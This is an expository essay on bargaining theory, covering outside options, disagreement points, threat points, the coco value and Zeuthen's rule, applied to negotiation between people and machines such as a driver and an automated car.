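The floor applies to the terms the parties would otherwise have agreed on. A person who receives 3 an hour during the dispute already gets 6.5 an hour from the agreement, so an option to leave for 6 an hour would not change the agreement. If both parties have outside options that exceed what they would get from the bargain, they will not reach an agreement.

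This result depends on when a party can leave. In the model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other party always has a last chance to keep it from leaving. The 1989 survey reports that Shaked changed this rule so that a party can leave after the other refuses its offer, as someone might by hanging up the telephone. The new rule produces several equilibria, and the other party believes the threat that an offer is final in some of them but not in others. The survey also calls it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options from a model that was not strictly comparable. A machine's off switch usually works at any moment, so it is not obvious which rule describes it best.

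If one party decides whether to leave at the same time as offers are made, the other has no chance to respond. *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Prouix and colleagues, 1995) studies a game in which one player claims a share of a cake while the other either makes a claim or opts out for a fixed payment. If the claims add up to more than the cake, both players get nothing, and if the second player opts out, the first gets nothing. With a cake of 10 and an opt-out payment of 3, any division that gives the second player at least 3 can be an equilibrium. But the second player will opt out if it expects a claim above 7, and the players then lose a deal that could have benefited both.

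Private information can make an outside option hurt its owner. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. A buyer with a low valuation can reveal it by delaying. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, the buyer is less able to do this, and buyers with high valuations no longer always accept the seller's offer at once. As a result, the seller can end up worse off than without the option. The floor therefore applies to parties who know each other's payoffs, and partners in a moving car often don't know them.

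### Experimental evidence

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested two ways of treating an outside option against each other. The first follows convention and uses the option as the disagreement payoff in Nash's solution. The second is based on optimal play in a model of the bargaining process, where the option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would actually go elsewhere. They report that the second approach predicted well in comparison with the first.

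The result supports the floor, but small options are weak evidence for it. When an option is worth 3 out of 10, the strategic model predicts an equal split between equally patient bargainers, but people who simply like equal splits would also choose one. An option worth 6 is more informative, because the model predicts 6 for its owner, the convention predicts 8, and an equal split would give the owner 5, which is less than the owner would get by leaving.

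Later work shows that bargainers are strongly drawn to equal splits. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), subjects earned their disagreement payoffs through a simple, repetitive task and then bargained over a fixed sum. Some pairs made one simultaneous demand each and received their disagreement payoffs if the demands were incompatible. Others exchanged proposals freely until a known deadline and received those payoffs if they had not agreed by then. Neither party could leave early for a payment, so these were disagreement payoffs in Nash's sense. In theory, each extra unit of a subject's disagreement payoff adds half a unit to that subject's agreed share.

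Most subjects responded less to changes in disagreement payoffs than theory predicted. The shortfall was largest when the parties made simultaneous demands and neither party's disagreement payoff exceeded half the sum being divided. Free bargaining produced a larger response, though still less than predicted. In about a quarter of cases, one party's disagreement payoff exceeded half the sum, so that party would have earned less from an equal split than from disagreement. Subjects then responded more under both sets of rules, but only free bargainers came close to the prediction.

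These findings complicate the case for floors, because people may pay little attention to a fallback worth less than half the sum even when in theory it should count in full. Seeing them ignore a small outside option therefore does not show that they considered whether the threat to leave was credible. Some people even agree to less than their fallback. Anbarci and Feltovich describe experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in 1982, in which one party's fallback was worth about 80 per cent of the sum, yet many pairs divided the sum equally. Those subjects bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement, which may have made it embarrassing to insist on more.

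### When a person can take over by hand

Manual work is the most obvious fallback in many joint tasks, and it can take any of the roles in the table. In a constructed example, a technician and a robot assemble furniture kits together but disagree about how to organise the work. The efficient arrangements give them payoffs that sum to 10 an hour. The technician can also assemble kits by hand, which is worth 3 an hour to the technician and 0 to the robot, because the robot's objective counts only the kits it helps to build.

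Manual work is an outside option if taking over ends the negotiation, as it would if the technician had to switch the robot off for the rest of the shift. The technician would lose by doing so, since an agreement is worth 5 an hour without any threat, so the possibility of manual work does not affect the agreement. It would do so only if manual work were worth more than 5 an hour.

If the technician can assemble kits while the robot keeps making proposals, and can accept one at any time, manual work is the state during the dispute. The technician then earns 3 an hour while they disagree, and the technician's share under the agreement moves to 6.5. A designer could therefore shift 1.5 an hour from the robot to the technician by keeping the robot available after a takeover, without changing the technician's skill or the value of manual work. Manual work can also be the breakdown outcome, for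 example if a fault may stop the robot at any time and leave the technician to finish alone.

Because the robot and the technician share the task, manual work may also serve the robot's objective. Suppose the robot's objective counts every finished kit, so that manual work is worth 4 an hour to it. If the technician works manually during the dispute, d becomes (3, 4) and the agreement is (4.5, 5.5). The technician now gets less than the 5 an hour they would get if all work stopped during a dispute, because their own effort reduces what the robot loses by disagreeing. If taking over ended the negotiation instead, the agreement would stay at (5, 5), because manual work would give each of them less than 5.

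When a driver and an automated system disagree about the route, someone still has to steer. A driver who takes the wheel for a few seconds is usually still in the dispute, so the payoffs during those seconds belong in the disagreement point, d. Switching the system off for the rest of the journey is an outside option. If the interface treats both actions as the same takeover, it is unclear which one the system should use in its calculations.

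In all these examples, the payoffs during the dispute were fixed in advance. In a joint task, they depend on what both partners do in the meantime: the technician may work slowly, and the robot may hold on to a part that the technician needs. *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* extends alternating offers to this situation by having the parties play a separate game in every period without agreement. If the parties are patient enough, the model can have several equilibria, some of them inefficient, so even fully rational parties with perfect information may delay agreement. The length of the delay depends on the payoffs in the game they play meanwhile, not on the discount factor. Some versions of the model have only one equilibrium, in which the parties agree immediately.

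## Guaranteed payoffs, equilibria and threats as disagreement points

When a technician and a robot can each choose actions during a dispute, the outcome depends on what both do, so one has to derive the disagreement point d from a game. The game lists the actions open to each party and the payoffs from every combination of actions. The usual candidates for d are the payoffs that the parties can guarantee themselves, the payoffs of an equilibrium, and the payoffs of threats that they choose before bargaining.

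The candidate disagreement points can lead to different agreements even in a small game. In an example from the lecture notes *Bargaining*, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Bottom | (3, 4) | (1, 0) |

The players can also agree on a lottery over these four outcomes. The efficient agreements are (3, 4), (5, 2) and every lottery between the two, and the payoffs in all of them sum to 7.

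### Security levels

A party's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Suppose the row player chooses Top with probability p. The expected payoff is 3(1 − p) against Left and 5p + (1 − p) against Right. Raising p lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the smaller of them is as large as possible when they are equal:

3 − 3p = 1 + 4p, so p = 2/7

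The row player then expects 15/7, about 2.14, against either action. The column player can guarantee 2 by choosing Left, but no more, because if the row player chooses Top, the column player gets 2 with either action. The disagreement point is therefore (15/7, 2).

These two payoffs sum to 29/7, which leaves 20/7 to gain. Nash's solution gives each player half of this gain, so the agreement is (25/7, 24/7), or about (3.57, 3.43). The players can reach it with a lottery that selects Bottom and Left with probability 5/7 and Top and Right with probability 2/7.

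Calculating a party's security level doesn't require predicting what its partner will do. But it assumes the partner will do whatever hurts that party most, even at its own expense, which is a strange assumption about a machine built to help. If either partner in a car can cause a crash, neither can guarantee itself more than its payoff from a crash. The disagreement point then consists of the payoffs from a crash, even though neither partner has any reason to cause one.

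The two levels are also calculated separately, so no single outcome may give both. Suppose a person and a machine always receive the same payoff, either 1 or 0, and only the person's action affects which. The person can guarantee 1 and the machine can guarantee only 0, so d = (1, 0), even though no outcome pays them different amounts. *Bargaining* avoids such cases by requiring the pair of security levels to be feasible.

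### Equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. As a disagreement point, it represents what two self-interested parties might do without an agreement, with no assumption that either wants to harm the other.

Bottom and Left form an equilibrium in the example. The row player would get 0 instead of 3 by switching to Top, and the column player would get 0 instead of 4 by switching to Right. Top and Right form another equilibrium, because the row player would get 1 instead of 5 by switching and the column player gets 2 either way. The equilibrium payoffs are (3, 4) and (5, 2). Both are efficient, so whichever one the players expect as d, no agreement can improve on it for both, and every solution that respects d returns d. The players still disagree about which equilibrium to expect, but the bargaining solution cannot settle this because it takes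 d as given.

The game has further equilibria because the column player is indifferent between Left and Right when the row player chooses Top. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, Top gives the row player 5 − 5q and Bottom gives 1 + 2q, so Top is a best reply if q is at most 4/7. The equilibrium payoffs (5 − 5q, 2) range from (5, 2) down to (15/7, 2), the pair of security levels. With any of these as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives each player an extra 2.5q. The row player's agreed payoff is 3 if the players expect Bottom and Left, and anything from 25/7 to 5 if they expect one of the other equilibria.

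### Threats chosen before bargaining

In 1953, Nash proposed another way to derive d. Each party first commits to a threat, the strategy it will follow if they fail to agree. The parties then bargain with the payoffs of the two threats as d. Both know this in advance, so each chooses the threat that will lead to the best agreement for itself. The resulting disagreement point is called a threat point when neither party could improve its agreed payoff by changing its threat.

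In the example, efficient payoffs sum to 7 and Nash's solution divides the gain over d equally. The row player therefore gets

x₁ = (7 + d₁ − d₂)/2

provided the result is between 3 and 5, where the line of efficient agreements ends. Only the difference d₁ − d₂ matters. The row player wants it to be as large as possible and the column player wants it to be as small as possible. The differences for the four outcomes are:

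| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −2 | 3 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

Left gives the smaller difference in both rows, so the column player threatens Left. The row player's best reply is Bottom, which gives a difference of −1. These threats give the payoffs (3, 4), and since that point is efficient, it is also the agreement. Threatening Top would not help the row player, who would still get 3 because the line of efficient agreements ends at (3, 4).

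The column player gets 4 here but only about 3.43 when security levels serve as d. The column player's security level is 2 because the row player might choose Top. But Top would leave the row player with 0 against Left. Security levels don't reflect this low payoff, but disagreement points based on threats do, because each party's threat affects both payoffs at d.

Threats also remove the problem of multiple equilibria. Along the efficient line, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the players have opposed interests when they choose threats. Their contest therefore has a single value, even if several pairs of threats produce it. Nash also derived the result from axioms, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) sets out. One axiom is that a party cannot benefit from having fewer threats available. Another is that, for either party, there is a way to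 restrict both parties to one threat each without improving that party's result.

The method depends on the parties' ability to commit to their threats. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, point out that Nash's method needs an umpire to make the parties carry out their threats if talks fail, because a party might then prefer to do something else. The 2×2 example needs no umpire, because Bottom and Left are best replies to each other.

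### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give a formula for the result of bargaining with threats when the parties can pay each other. They split a game into a team game, in which both players receive the average of their two payoffs, and a competitive game, in which each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. A player's coco (cooperative-competitive) value is the highest payoff in the team game plus the payoff that the player can guarantee itself in the competitive game.

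In the 2×2 example, the averages of the two players' payoffs are 1 and 3.5 in the top row and 3.5 and 0.5 in the bottom row, so the best team payoff is 3.5 each. The competitive game consists of half the differences in the table above, and its value is −0.5 for the row player and 0.5 for the column player. Adding these values to the team payoff gives a coco value of (3, 4), the same as the result from Nash's threats.

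In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they can sell 100. One seller earns $1 per hot dog and the other earns $2. If they choose the same place, they split its demand equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. Their highest possible total is $240, with the $1 seller at the airport and the $2 seller alone at the beach. The coco value adds half of the $90 gain to each seller's earnings without an agreement, giving them $95 and $145. To reach it, the $2 seller pays the $1 seller $55 to go to the airport.

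Kalai and Kalai report that with such payments, the threat-based solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten, and Kalai and Robert Rosenthal all give the same result. These solutions start from different bargaining rules, including the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. But money makes the efficient edge a straight line without caps, and each rule divides the gain equally on such a line. Only each party's strength in a conflict remains to be determined.

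The formula also covers private information. In a second version of the example, the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days, which are equally likely, and only the $1 seller knows the weather. The coco value is then (115, 145). If neither seller knew the weather, expected demand at the beach would be 100 and the value would again be (95, 145), so the forecast is worth $20 to the seller who has it and does not change the other's payoff. A driving system that knows about traffic ahead is in a similar position to the informed seller. However, Kalai and Kalai restrict their theory to information that the parties can check afterwards, such as the weather, which would exclude a driver's private liking for the coastal road.

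The formula needs both payoffs in a common unit, which a person and a machine usually lack. Suppose an engineer doubles the column player's payoffs in the 2×2 example, and the parties treat the new numbers as if they were dollars. In the competitive game, the row player's best threat against Left is now Top instead of Bottom. Top and Left give payoffs of (0, 4), and the coco value is (3.5, 7.5). The column player's 7.5 equals 3.75 on the old scale. The change of units has shifted the agreement in the row player's favour and turned a harmless threat into a damaging one. Nash's version without payments does not depend on the units and still selects Bottom and Left.

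### When a threat leaves a party worse off than an equilibrium

Treutlein gives an example in which one player has an action whose only use is to hurt the other. With descriptive names for the actions, and Player 1's payoff first, the game is:

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shares | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Player 1 keeps | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

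Keeping is each player's best action whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium gives payoffs of (3, 3). With (3, 3) as the disagreement point d, Nash's solution is (4, 4), and each player gains 1.

If Player 2 can commit to punishing, the threat point is (−3, 2). Between (2, 5) and (4, 4), Player 1 loses 2 for every 1 that Player 2 gains, and the product of their gains over the threat point is largest at (2.5, 4.75). Player 1 accepts 2.5 because the alternative is −3, but would have had 3 without negotiation. Carrying out the threat would lower Player 2's payoff by only 1 compared with keeping, but would lower Player 1's by 6.

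Security levels do not protect Player 1 any better. Player 1 can guarantee only −3, because Player 2 might punish, while Player 2 can guarantee 3 by keeping. The pair (−3, 3) would require Player 2 to punish and keep at the same time, and it lies outside the feasible set. Maximising the product of gains from that point anyway would give (2, 5), which is even worse for Player 1 than the outcome under the threat.

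Treutlein proves a limit on what threats can achieve. A party always gets at least as much from the agreement as it would from its best reply to the other party's threat, so it never gets less than its security level. In this game the limit is −3, which offers little protection.

Treutlein raises two objections to threat points. People often cannot credibly commit to an action they would rather not take when the time comes. And if one party does commit in order to coerce the other, it seems reasonable for the other to refuse to treat the threat as its starting point. The first objection has less force for machines, since a designer can program a car to brake to a halt whenever the driver rejects its route, even if stopping benefits nobody. That makes the second objection more important, because using a threat point as d would reward a manufacturer for building in the most damaging response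 it could. The blog post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* notes that in the games behind the coco value, each side tries to maximise its own utility minus its opponent's, and then looks for solutions that depend less on threats.

Excluding threats from the disagreement point requires some view of what would have happened without them. That view is especially hard to form in Treutlein's own subject, evidential cooperation in large worlds. Agents in distant parts of the universe, who can never communicate, might still help with one another's goals, because each agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose. There is no offer to refuse, so it is unclear what the disagreement point should represent. Treutlein thinks the equilibrium in which every agent pursues its own values is a natural default, but leaves the question open.

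One reason for doubt is an example with three players whose equilibrium payoffs are (5, 5, 15). The first two can get 8 each by cooperating without the third, who then gets at most 5. These two would therefore reject any agreement that guarantees the third player its equilibrium payoff of 15. The outcome without a general agreement depends on which smaller agreements would replace it.

The same question arises in a milder form for a car that estimates the driver's preferences, computes a compromise and carries it out without exchanging proposals. No talks can fail, so d is an assumption in the calculation. The designer still has to decide whether d represents the car acting alone, the driver acting alone or both pursuing conflicting aims.

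### A disagreement outcome for every feasible set

Each method so far produces a single disagreement point d, and the bargaining solution then divides the remaining gain by a separate rule. Esteban and Sákovics object that a party's strength in a conflict therefore determines d but has no further influence on how the parties divide the gains above it. They replace the point with a disagreement function D, which gives what the parties would get from a conflict over any feasible set S. They stress that D describes the actual conflict and that the modeller is not free to choose it.

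Their example is an inheritance of 10 euros that two siblings must divide. A legal dispute would waste 7 euros on fees and leave the stronger sibling with 2 and the weaker with 1. Since neither would accept less, they can settle those 3 euros at once. A fight over the remaining 7 would waste 4 and again give the siblings 2 and 1, so they can settle those amounts too, which brings the settled shares to 4 and 2. The siblings can repeat this reasoning until nothing remains in dispute. They end with 20/3 and 10/3, the same two-to-one ratio as their payoffs from a fight. Nash's solution would give them 5.5 and 4.5, because it equally splits the 7 euros left after the first settlement.

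The argument rests on one axiom: the agreement should not change if the parties discard every option that gives someone less than disagreement would. If the disagreement point d is fixed, this axiom constrains the agreement very little. With a disagreement function, discarding options changes the feasible set and therefore the disagreement point, which rules out more options. Esteban and Sákovics prove that repeating this process leads to a single efficient agreement if, at every step, disagreement would give at least one party noticeably more than the worst it could get from the remaining options.

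If the parties are dividing a fixed sum and a conflict would give each party a fixed proportion of whatever is at stake, their agreed shares are proportional to their disagreement payoffs. The amount that a conflict would waste then doesn't affect the shares, although it has a large effect under Nash's solution. If the siblings' dispute wasted only 1 euro and left them with 6 and 3, Nash's solution would give them 6.5 and 3.5, compared with 5.5 and 4.5 when the dispute wastes 7.

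Esteban and Sákovics also derive a disagreement function from a contest in which each party spends effort to win the whole sum. A party's chance of winning depends on its effort multiplied by its power. In equilibrium both spend the same effort, so each party's chance of winning equals its share of power. If one party has two thirds of the power and an effort of r costs r³/3, the parties expect 16/27 and 7/27 of the sum after costs. The agreement gives the stronger party 16/23, or about 70 per cent, whereas Nash's solution would give it two thirds.

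This approach needs no umpire because the conflict comes after the talks, when the parties act in their own interest. It also yields a single agreement for any number of parties. If the conflict has several equilibria, Esteban and Sákovics suggest using each party's lowest equilibrium payoff. In the 2×2 example this gives (15/7, 2), which settles the choice between the equilibria for the original feasible set. But the payoff table does not specify the conflict over a smaller set, so it does not determine the whole function.

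Anyone who uses the method must therefore know much more than a single disagreement point. The parties must also honour partial agreements even if talks later break down, or the siblings could not treat the first 3 euros as settled. A technician and a robot might do this by assigning some kits to each and negotiating only over the rest. A driver and a car at a junction cannot, because they cannot agree on only part of a left turn.

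The division can also be very harsh on the weaker party. In the furniture example, where the technician could get 3 an hour from manual work during a dispute and the robot could get nothing, Nash's solution gave the technician 6.5 of the 10. If manual work always yields three tenths of whatever is in dispute, the disagreement function gives the technician all 10, because the technician can secure something at every step and the robot can secure nothing. Esteban and Sákovics present their theory as a prediction of which agreements parties can reach, regardless of whether those agreements are morally justified. A designer who wants a fair division would need a separate argument for starting from the parties' relative strength.

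## Why a fallback is hard to fix in advance with a person

A designer who writes the programs on both sides of a negotiation can decide beforehand what happens if neither program accepts an offer. Research on automated negotiation calls this outcome the conflict deal, and its payoffs are the disagreement point d. Rothfuß argues that nobody can define a conflict deal in advance when one party is a person and the two partners count as equals.

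### Conflict deals between programs

Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, consider machines built by different designers for different purposes. The designers agree beforehand on the rules their machines will use to negotiate. In the easiest cases, the machines' tasks do not interfere with each other. Two delivery robots, for example, have letters for the same town and might save distance by exchanging some of them. If they cannot agree, each delivers its own letters. If a robot's own round is five kilometres and an agreement shortens it to three, the robot gains two kilometres. Negotiating on these terms is safe because, at worst, the robot travels the round it would have travelled anyway.

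Other goals exclude each other, as when two robots want the same pair of blocks stacked in opposite orders. The conflict deal can then be a coin toss in which the winner reaches its goal and the loser gets nothing. In a constructed example, each robot values its goal at 10, and reaching it takes effort equivalent to 4. The winner ends up with 6, so each robot gets 3 on average and d = (3, 3).

The robots may still have something to negotiate about, since Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that agents in outright conflict can cooperate up to a point. Suppose half the effort goes into preparation that both goals require. This takes 2 units of effort for one robot working alone, but only 0.5 each if they work together. They can prepare together and then toss the coin. The winner then puts in another 2 units to achieve a goal worth 10, a net gain of 8. Each robot therefore expects half of 8, minus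 the 0.5 for preparation, which is 3.5.

These arrangements rest on assumptions that suit machines. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the designers can convert the agents' payoffs into common units, that either agent can perform either part of a joint plan at the same cost, and that agents keep their public commitments. The robot that loses the toss has to stand aside, and it will if its designer has programmed it to. Game theory's ideal player adopts rules before the game and follows them throughout. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this player an imperfect model of human behaviour but an appropriate one for computers.

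### Zeuthen's rule

The conflict deal also influences negotiations that succeed. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule in 1930 for deciding which of two bargainers should concede next, and designers of automated negotiators have adopted it. Each party compares what it would lose by accepting the other's current offer with what it would lose if the talks failed:

risk = (payoff from own offer − payoff from the other's offer) / (payoff from own offer − payoff from the conflict deal)

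A party with a ratio close to 1 loses almost as much by giving in as by failing to agree, so it risks little by holding out. The party with the lower ratio concedes just enough to make the other party's ratio the lower one.

In a constructed example, programs A and B divide 10 in whole units, and the conflict deal gives both of them nothing. A proposes (9, 1) and B proposes (4, 6). A would lose 5 by accepting B's offer and 9 through conflict, so its ratio is 5/9. B would lose 5 by accepting A's offer and 6 through conflict, so its ratio is 5/6. A's ratio is lower, so A concedes. The smallest concession that makes A's ratio the higher one is (5, 5), which B accepts. If the conflict deal is worth 4 to A instead, A's ratio rises to 5/5, B concedes first, and the programs end at (7, 3).

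Both results are Nash's solution for the conflict deal in question, and this is no coincidence. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two parties' gains from A's offer, and h₁ and h₂ their gains from B's offer, all measured from the conflict deal. A's ratio is 1 − h₁/g₁ and B's is 1 − g₂/h₂. A has the lower ratio when

h₁h₂ > g₁g₂

so the party whose offer has the smaller product of gains always concedes. Each concession produces an offer with a larger product than the one it has to beat, until no larger product is available.

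Without a conflict deal, the rule's denominator is undefined, so a program cannot use the rule to determine which side should concede next, even in a negotiation that would have ended in agreement.

### The argument against a conflict deal

Rothfuß adapts automated negotiation to a person and a machine. He keeps most of its components but drops the conflict deal. His reasons, which he gives at several points, fit together as follows:

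1. A conflict deal is an outcome that every party has accepted before the deadline passes.
2. Programs can meet this condition because their designers can write the acceptance into them.
3. Nobody can program a person, and the designer does not generally know how a person reasons or what each outcome is worth to that person.
4. The partners have equal rights, so the designer may not impose a default that lets one of them prevail.
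5. It is therefore impossible to define a conflict deal in advance.

He calls partners with equal rights *emancipated*. He wants them because each may know something about the road that the other does not, and a partner who always decides can ignore what the other knows. A conflict deal that favours either partner would bring this problem back, because that partner could refuse every offer and wait.

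### Acceptance, estimates and equal treatment

A person can accept a default without explaining why. At the start of a journey, the car could ask the driver what it should do if they cannot agree on a turn. The driver's answer would count as prior acceptance even if the designer knew nothing about the driver's reasoning. An unequal default also need not violate equal rights if both parties chose it freely.

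The law could also supply a fallback. Rothfuß notes that it usually gives the human higher authority, as with driver assistance systems, but gives it to the machine in a few cases, such as electronic stability control. He could reply that a legal priority is the inequality he wants to avoid. That objection works against most existing law, but not against a fallback set by consent.

Consent does not bind a person as code binds a program. A driver who agreed at breakfast that the car should go straight on may still seize the wheel at the junction. Rothfuß also insists that people must remain able to switch the machine off. The conflict deal is then only a forecast, and the machine has to allow for the chance that the driver does something else. Prior consent is also general, and someone who accepts "straight on" as a rule has not considered the junction where it leads to a toll bridge.

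A designer might want to know what will happen after a failure and what that outcome will be worth to the person. The claim that a person's reasoning is unknown confuses these two questions. A manufacturer can build a car that continues straight after a failure without knowing anything about the driver's utility function. The disagreement point then exists, but the car cannot calculate its value to the driver.

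An estimate may be good enough for that calculation. Suppose a person and a machine divide 10, the machine's fallback payoff is 0, and the machine estimates the person's fallback payoff at 3. Nash's solution then gives the person 6.5. If the person's true fallback payoff is 5, they should have received 7.5, but they still gain 1.5 by accepting. They have reason to refuse only if the true figure is above 6.5, so the estimate can be too low by as much as 3.5 without preventing an agreement.

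A person's fallback is hard to estimate from their behaviour. Rothfuß's automation uses a person's offers to infer how quickly they are conceding. But they may concede quickly because they have a poor fallback or because they dislike arguing, and the offers look the same in both cases. Rothfuß also cites research that found negotiating behaviour varies from person to person, with no general pattern a designer could assume. Zlotkin and Rosenschein make a related point about two cars approaching an intersection. Each can tell from the other's lane where it is going, but brief observation reveals much less about how much it would give up to get there.

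Not knowing a partner's payoffs makes the disagreement point d harder to compute, but people can evidently still reach agreement. Rothfuß mentions an experiment from his own project in which pairs of people made joint decisions although they could communicate only through touch.

Requiring equal treatment does not settle the default either, because more than one default treats the partners equally. A stop gives neither partner the turn it wants, and a fair coin gives both the same chance of getting it. In the junction example, a left turn is worth 10 to the driver and 2 to the system, and a right turn is worth 4 and 8, so a fair coin is worth (7, 5). The coin favours neither partner in advance, and its chances are equal however the driver's units compare with the system's.

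If the coin toss is the fallback, though, the partners have nothing to negotiate, because (7, 5) is already efficient. Making the toss less attractive does not help much. If waiting for it lowers each partner's payoff by 1, then d = (6, 4), and Nash's solution is still (7, 5), which the partners can reach by agreeing to toss the coin at once. The robots with the blocks could gain by preparing together before their toss, but a driver and a car have no preparation to share.

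A coin toss also gives a mild preference the same weight as an urgent one. Rothfuß wants a process that weighs how much each partner's choice matters, for instance when the automation rejects a manoeuvre as unsafe. A coin toss would still select that manoeuvre half the time. This is a good reason not to settle driving decisions by coin toss, but it is separate from inequality.

Rothfuß's own account of equality further weakens the argument. He concedes that partners cannot keep equal authority if they fail to agree and a deadline forces a decision, and he adds that the same is true among programs and among people. Yet programs have conflict deals, so equality alone cannot make such a deal impossible. The relevant difference is that a designer can accept the deal on a program's behalf and guarantee that the program will comply.

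The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. A designer can specify what the car will do, often get the driver's consent to it, and estimate its value. But the designer cannot guarantee that the driver will abide by it, or that it will be worth the same at every junction. The estimate may still be enough for a calculation that needs only a rough value of d.

### One vehicle in a changing world

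Even if the driver reveals every preference and will accept any reasonable default, the designer still has to find one, which is difficult because the driver and the machine share the vehicle.

Under the delivery robots' conflict deal, each robot does its own tasks alone. The driver and the system have no such fallback at the junction. Alone, the driver would turn left and get 10, and the system would turn right and get 8. But one car cannot do both, so (10, 8) lies outside the feasible set. The two payoffs in any efficient agreement sum to only 12, so no agreement gives both partners what they would get alone.

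Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe the same problem with a married couple who own one car and work in different places. Without the other, each would take the car. They can share it if the husband drives his wife to work before going to his own job, but he has to make a detour. If the baseline is the trip he would make alone, the arrangement counts as a loss for him and he should refuse it, even if the alternative is that neither of them gets to work.

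They replace the cost of acting alone with the *worth* of a goal, the highest cost an agent would bear to achieve it. The husband's gain is then the worth of getting to work minus the cost of the longer drive. In effect, this makes the fallback a world in which nobody has acted and neither goal is met.

That baseline makes sense while the couple are still at home. A car approaching a junction has no such state to remain in, because it keeps moving during the dispute. The result of "carry on as before" depends on where the car is when the time runs out, so that fallback is not neutral. If the car is already in the left-turn lane, carrying on means turning left, and whoever chose the lane, perhaps before there was any dispute, also chose d. The driver can then get 10 by prolonging the argument and, by Zeuthen's rule, has no reason to concede anything.

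The same fallback can be much worse for one partner than for the other. If the car stops, a driver on the way to an appointment may lose a great deal, while a system that counts only fuel and safety loses little. A driver with nothing planned may hardly mind, but a system that also counts the delay to traffic behind loses heavily. The table gives Nash's solution at the junction for different fallbacks, using constructed payoffs with the driver's listed first.

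| Fallback | Payoffs at d | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, past both turns | (3, 3) | (6, 6) |
| Stop, with the driver in a hurry | (0, 4) | (4, 8) |
| Stop, with traffic behind | (4, 0) | (8, 4) |
| Fair coin | (7, 5) | (7, 5) |
| Carry on, already in the left-turn lane | (10, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Each gets its own best turn | (10, 8) | None |

If the driver is in a hurry, the agreement is to turn right with certainty. If there is traffic behind, the agreement is to turn left with probability two in three. The car does the same thing in both cases when no agreement is reached, so an engineer who specified only "stop" would not know which turn the bargain favored.

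The system's column in this table also comes from its designer, who can improve the system's bargaining position by raising its fallback payoff, as the first section showed. The designer can also improve that position through the worth assigned to the system's goal. In an example by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, two agents have to move some blocks, and the lowest-cost plan has one part that costs 6 and another that costs 2. The first agent's goal is worth 3 to it and the second's is worth 6, so the total worth exceeds the total cost by 1. To share this gain equally, they use a lottery that gives the first agent the part that costs 2 with probability 7/8. Its expected cost is 2.5, and the second agent's is 5.5.

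The agent that cares more about its goal therefore does more of the work, although the two are otherwise in the same position. Both therefore have an incentive to understate how much their goals are worth to them. If the second agent declared a worth of 5.2 instead of 6, its expected cost would fall to 5.1. If it declared less than 5, the declared worths would no longer cover the cost of the plan and there would be no deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict and a tolerant way of handling such declarations and find the strict one more stable and the tolerant one more efficient.

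A designer can strengthen a machine's bargaining position without making it pretend. If the machine's objective gives little weight to reaching the destination, it loses little when talks fail, so it gets better terms from a driver who has to be somewhere.

### When both partners have the same utility function

None of this matters if the partners rank all outcomes and lotteries alike. Suppose every outcome is worth u to the driver and also u to the system. The feasible set is then a line on which the two payoffs are always equal, and the outcome of a failure lies on it too, at (d, d). Nash's solution maximises

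(u − d)²

over outcomes with u at least as high as d, and the maximum is always at the highest available u. The Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions select the same payoff. Changing d alters how much the partners would lose by failing, but it does not alter what they should do. The same holds if the system's numbers are the driver's on a different scale.

There may be more than one way to get the best payoff in this case. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that a game with a common payoff is a single decision problem for a central planner who chooses everyone's actions. Separate agents can still fail, because each may pick a different one of several equally good joint actions. If a driver and a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and one steers left while the other steers right, they may hit it. They need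 a convention, such as always passing on the left, but they have nothing to bargain over because either side gives the same payoff.

The fallback matters little when the partners' interests nearly coincide, and most when their best outcomes are far apart. If a left turn is worth (10, 9) and a right turn (9, 10), no choice of the fallback d can shift either partner's payoff by more than 1 among the efficient agreements.

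A designer could try to avoid the problem by giving the car the driver's own utility function, but this requires the knowledge that Rothfuß considers unavailable. The car's objective would also include other road users only to the extent that the driver cares about them. The car could still report a jam, but it would have no basis for objecting to a manoeuvre that the driver considers an acceptable risk.

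### Disagreement about what is fair

Two partners may know each other's payoffs, agree on what happens after a failure, and still differ over which agreement is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement and focuses on learning systems that separate companies train and then deploy without coordinating.

In the simplest examples, two players would rather go to a concert together than apart, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If the game is symmetric, the obvious answer is to flip a fair coin that both players can see. This gives them equal expected payoffs, and every impartial standard recommends it. Asymmetric games have no such obvious answer. In a hypothetical version at the junction, a left turn is worth 4 to the driver and 1 to the system, a right turn is worth 2 to each, and both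 get nothing if they fail to agree.

- The highest total is 5, from the left turn.
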